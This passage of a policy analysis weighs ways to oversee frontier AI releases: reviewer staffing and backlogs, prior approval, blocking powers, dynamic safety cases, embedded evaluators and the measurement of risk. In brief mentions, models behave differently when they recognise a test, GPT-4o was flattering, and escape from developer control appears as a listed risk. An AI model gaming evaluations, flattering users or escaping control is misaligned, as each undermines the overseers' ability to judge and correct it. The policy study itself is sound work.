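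Eleven assessors would be about a quarter of the AI Office's safety unit. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, including overheads, they would use a third of CAISSI's budget, and 33 assessors would use nearly all of it. The 92 assessors in the bottom row would cost about $27.5 million, nearly all of the 2027 request. Computing costs would be extra. The UK institute warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

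None of these sums is large for a government. Hiring is probably harder than funding, because the regulator would compete with the developers for the same people.

### When submissions outrun the reviewers

Suppose the regulator hires eleven assessors to review an expected 40 submissions a year, but developers send 56. The assessors can finish about 40, so the backlog grows by roughly 16 that year.

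| After | Submissions waiting | Wait before a new review starts |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 16 | 5 months |
| Two years | 31 | 9 months |
| Three years | 47 | 14 months |

The three-month review comes on top of that wait. To keep up without hiring, the regulator would have to cut each review from 60 assessor-days to 43. It could also raise the threshold for a material change, but it would then miss more of the serious changes.

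A regulator with enough staff for the average year would still have queues, because releases bunch together. The three largest American developers together made one release in January 2026 and seven in September. Eleven assessors can finish three or four reviews a month, so September's submissions alone would have occupied them for two months.

### A delay doesn't have to mean fewer releases

Suppose a developer has a new version ready on the first of every month, starting in March. With a three-month review, it releases the March version on 1 June, the April version on 1 July and so on. It still makes twelve releases a year, but its customers always use a version three months older than the newest one. It makes fewer releases only if reviewers run out of time or if the regulator, like HSE, refuses overlapping submissions.

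The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, its Capabilities Index, and a model typically leads that index for about seven weeks. A model that would have led at the start of a 13-week review could be behind two newer models by the end.

A review shortens a developer's lead only if its competitors don't have to wait as well. If every developer has the same three-month review, models arrive 13 weeks late in the same order, and each still leads for its usual seven weeks. So the commercial harm depends mostly on which developers the rule doesn't cover. An American approval law would put American developers behind Chinese ones in other countries where both sell, though it could also make Chinese models wait for approval in the American market.

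A uniform delay would still make customers wait three months for improvements, including better defences against attacks. Unless the rule covered internal use, the developer's own staff could use the new version during that time, so the gap between what the company has and what the public has seen would grow.

A fixed review period would also make corrections dangerously slow. OpenAI took about four days to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o, and a mandatory three-month wait to restore the previous model would have kept the faulty one in use. An approval law for AI would need a quicker route for corrections, like the FDA's special supplement for safety warnings. Restoring a version the regulator has already accepted should need no review.

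### The case for approval

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, set out a detailed proposal for regulatory review before release in *Safe before sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2023), which draws on the FDA's regulation of drugs and devices. Under the proposal, developers would have to prove that their models are safe, and regulators would examine the evidence directly at several points in a model's life. Stein and Dunlop propose funding this with mandatory industry fees. In an example with 33 assessors, the fee would be about $245,000 per submission.

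Their proposal makes most sense for models whose weights the developer publishes, since the developer can't withdraw those after a bad review. Approval also gives developers a reason to want the regulator properly staffed, because a shortage of reviewers would hold up their releases. OpenAI has already asked policymakers to put more money into the American center, according to ABC News.

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act*, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy an advanced model unless they take part. The bill doesn't say that a model must pass. It would also have the department propose permanent rules, which could be stricter. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two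 senators pressed for a vote after the summer's hacking incidents, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough".

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines the analogy with drug regulation and finds that approval would fit AI badly in several places if applied without adaptation. Daniel Carpenter is a political scientist known for his history of the FDA.

Reviewing a model before release is harder than reviewing a drug in several ways. The product is harder to define, because a drug is a particular molecule at a particular dose, whereas a model changes every few weeks and behaves differently with different tools. The harm is also deeply uncertain. Researchers can count deaths or heart attacks among patients in a drug trial, but they can't run a trial that counts catastrophic cyberattacks. The risks may also spread from one user to people who never chose the product.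 Responsibility is divided between the developer, the companies that fine-tune the model and those that build products on it.

Each of these difficulties has a partial answer. The law could define the product as one set of weights together with its tools and filters, and it could place duties on customers who modify a model, as the EU does when the modification uses more than a certain amount of computing. The uncertainty about harm is harder to resolve. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval, but they think regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better methods of testing.

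### The case for notice and disclosure

The Trump administration opposes prior approval on principle. Its June order rules out using the voluntary scheme to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". House Speaker Mike Johnson has said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules. Some senators accept that voluntary schemes aren't enough but prefer disclosure to prior approval. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) describes a bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements on certain AI companies.

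The better arguments for notification concern the regulator's knowledge more than the industry's speed. One, made by Carpenter and Ezell, is that notification helps the regulator learn. A regulator that receives a report on every update for two years will find out how many updates there are, how developers classify them and which tests predict trouble. It could then use that evidence to set a threshold for prior acceptance. Another is that a regulator that approves a model it doesn't understand gives the developer an official endorsement, as opponents of safety cases for Californian refineries warned.

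A regulator learns from reports only if developers have to send them and someone reads them. In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) pointed out that the White House's voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if officials drew the criteria too narrowly or if the window was too short to find the risks. The White House finished the scheme's details in August but still hadn't published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). So outsiders could not check which models the scheme covered.

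### Powers to stop a model

Several American proposals would allow releases by default but let the government block a dangerous one, much as Article 19 of the Seveso Directive does for chemical plants. Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models and impose a general duty of care on developers, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, the FRONTIER Act, from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models.

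CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a narrower draft that Anthropic has circulated. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer could pay them, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a listed kind would have 72 hours to report it. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model, and no other agency could do so.

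The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

If evaluators finished an examination on 1 March and found such a risk, the department would hear by 4 March, and the judge might act within days. But the examinations are periodic and the draft doesn't make any release wait for one, so a dangerous version released in January would already have been in use for about two months. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

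The American government has already stopped models without a law of this kind. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic suspended its two models in June because of American export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June. Customers lost access for 19 days. A month's review before launch would have delayed Anthropic longer but spared customers the interruption. Under Anthropic's draft bill, officials would have had to convince a judge.

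### Safety cases that update with the model

*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reduce the number of full reviews. In other industries, companies usually revise safety cases by hand, which is slow and expensive. The paper borrows from work on self-driving cars and describes software that connects each claim in a safety case to measurements of the system. When a measurement crosses a set limit, the software marks the claim, and whatever depends on it, for revision. The paper demonstrates the method on a template safety case about hacking ability.

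Suppose a safety case written in December includes the claim that a model can't break into a well-defended network without expert help. The evidence is a test in which the model succeeds in 20 per cent of attempts, below the developer's limit of 25 per cent. In March a new version succeeds in 27 per cent. The software flags the claim, and the developer has to find better evidence, add safeguards or hold the release.

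A regulator could approve a change plan in advance, as the FDA does, by accepting the safety case and its limits once and then asking for a submission only when an update crosses a limit. If updates within the limits accounted for 30 of the 40 submissions a year, ten full reviews would remain. At 60 days each, they would take fewer than three assessors. The regulator would also need time to examine the limits before accepting them, and it would have most of its influence at that stage.

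The method can detect only what someone has chosen to measure. OpenAI had no test for flattery in April 2025, so software of this kind would have approved the GPT-4o update. Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that the original safety argument still has to be correct, particularly for severe risks. A test result might also cross a limit by chance, or stay within it because the test is too easy.

### Evaluators inside the company

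In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. The research organisation Apollo Research explained why this is needed in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when it may already have been in use inside the company for months. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo adds that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The July attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have prevented it.

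Anthropic has gone furthest so far. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR employee-like access. The six team members have company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or certain details of how the models are built.

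METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes a system with three levels of evaluators, with only METR at the top. Organisations at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish freely.

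OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo and METR. Apollo is to provide a team of six for four months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that American bank regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison helps explain the evaluators' access but not their authority, because bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only publish. The companies also choose their evaluators and can end the arrangement. Anthropic pays Accenture, another of its evaluators, for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan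 to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that the teams are big enough. He said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and still leave some unread.

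Krell is probably right about a full audit, but resident teams have an advantage over a queue of submissions because their size depends on the number of developers, and more releases don't necessarily require more people. Five teams of six would need 30 people. The same number of assessors at a regulator could complete 110 reviews a year at 60 assessor-days each, or 37 at 180 days each. So for 40 releases a year, resident teams would need far more people than quick reviews and slightly fewer than thorough ones. They could also see the training runs and internal uses that a review before release would miss.

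Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests that the developer state its safety claims and that evaluators use the time to try to verify or disprove each one and report publicly. HSE's specialists assess an offshore safety case in much the same way, but HSE then decides whether to accept it. Registered evaluators like those in Anthropic's draft bill would at least have a government department to report to.

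### Whether a model has a stable baseline

Prior acceptance, advance notice and change plans all rely on comparing the new version with an accepted one. This is easier for AI in one respect than for a chemical plant, whose operator cannot keep last year's plant for comparison. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the accepted model and run the same tests on it and the new version, as IMVARIA did with its lung-scan software.

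The same model can be harmless in a chat window and dangerous with a web browser, a password and an instruction to work overnight, so the baseline would have to record the tools, standing instructions, filters, reasoning settings and monitoring as well as the weights. Developers could record all of these, since they control most of them, but customers decide what to connect to the model and might add a powerful tool the day after the review.

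The baseline document is a bigger obstacle to review than the model itself. A nuclear engineer can check a change against the accidents listed in the plant's safety report. Reports on AI models differ between companies and change in form from one release to the next. An assessor who wanted to know which claims the March update affected would often have to work out what the claims were first. Apollo's proposal to make developers state their claims would help even if no law required prior acceptance.

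The June order avoids the problem by using a fixed threshold, so nobody has to identify the previous version or estimate how much has changed. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, decides whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". However, the threshold doesn't distinguish between models above it, so a covered model could double its hacking ability without changing category. The threshold is also classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The paper proposes independent research centres as assessors, and accepts that they would add time and cost.

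### Whether anyone can measure the increase in risk

A screening test also needs to show whether a change makes harm more likely. An Irish chemical operator can start with HSA's tables of leak frequencies and calculate a yearly risk of death. AI developers have test scores, which are difficult to convert into a risk for several reasons.

A difference between two models' test scores can be due to chance. If the December model succeeds in 20 of 100 hacking tasks and the March version in 27, the 7-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the update might be no better at hacking. With 1,000 tasks and the same success rates, the margin shrinks to about 4 points and the increase is clear. A developer that wanted to call the update minor could choose the smaller test.

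The result also depends on how much testers spend on computing. The UK institute found that cheaper tests can understate what a model can do. Suppose both versions succeed in 5 per cent of tasks when each attempt gets $10 of computing, but at $1,000 the old version succeeds in 20 per cent and the new version in 45 per cent. An assessor who spent only $10 per attempt would see no difference. A rule would therefore have to set a budget high enough to reflect what a serious attacker could afford.

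Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic lists the ability to notice this among the things evaluators need. Nuclear engineers don't have this problem when they test a valve, because inspection doesn't change how fast it opens.

Even a perfect score wouldn't give the frequency of attacks. Nobody has the records to calculate how many more attacks would follow if a model solved 27 per cent of tasks instead of 20. The number depends on who uses the model, what they want and how well the targets defend themselves. Section 50.59's test for accident frequency, "more than a minimal increase", therefore can't work for AI as it does for a pump.

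Other parts of the nuclear test do not require estimating how often something will happen. An assessor can ask whether the new version could cause a kind of harm that the last report didn't consider, whether it weakens a safeguard that report relied on, or whether the developer has changed its method of testing. If the December report had relied on the imaginary model's weakness at hacking, an assessor could see that the March 2027 update undermined the report without estimating any probabilities.
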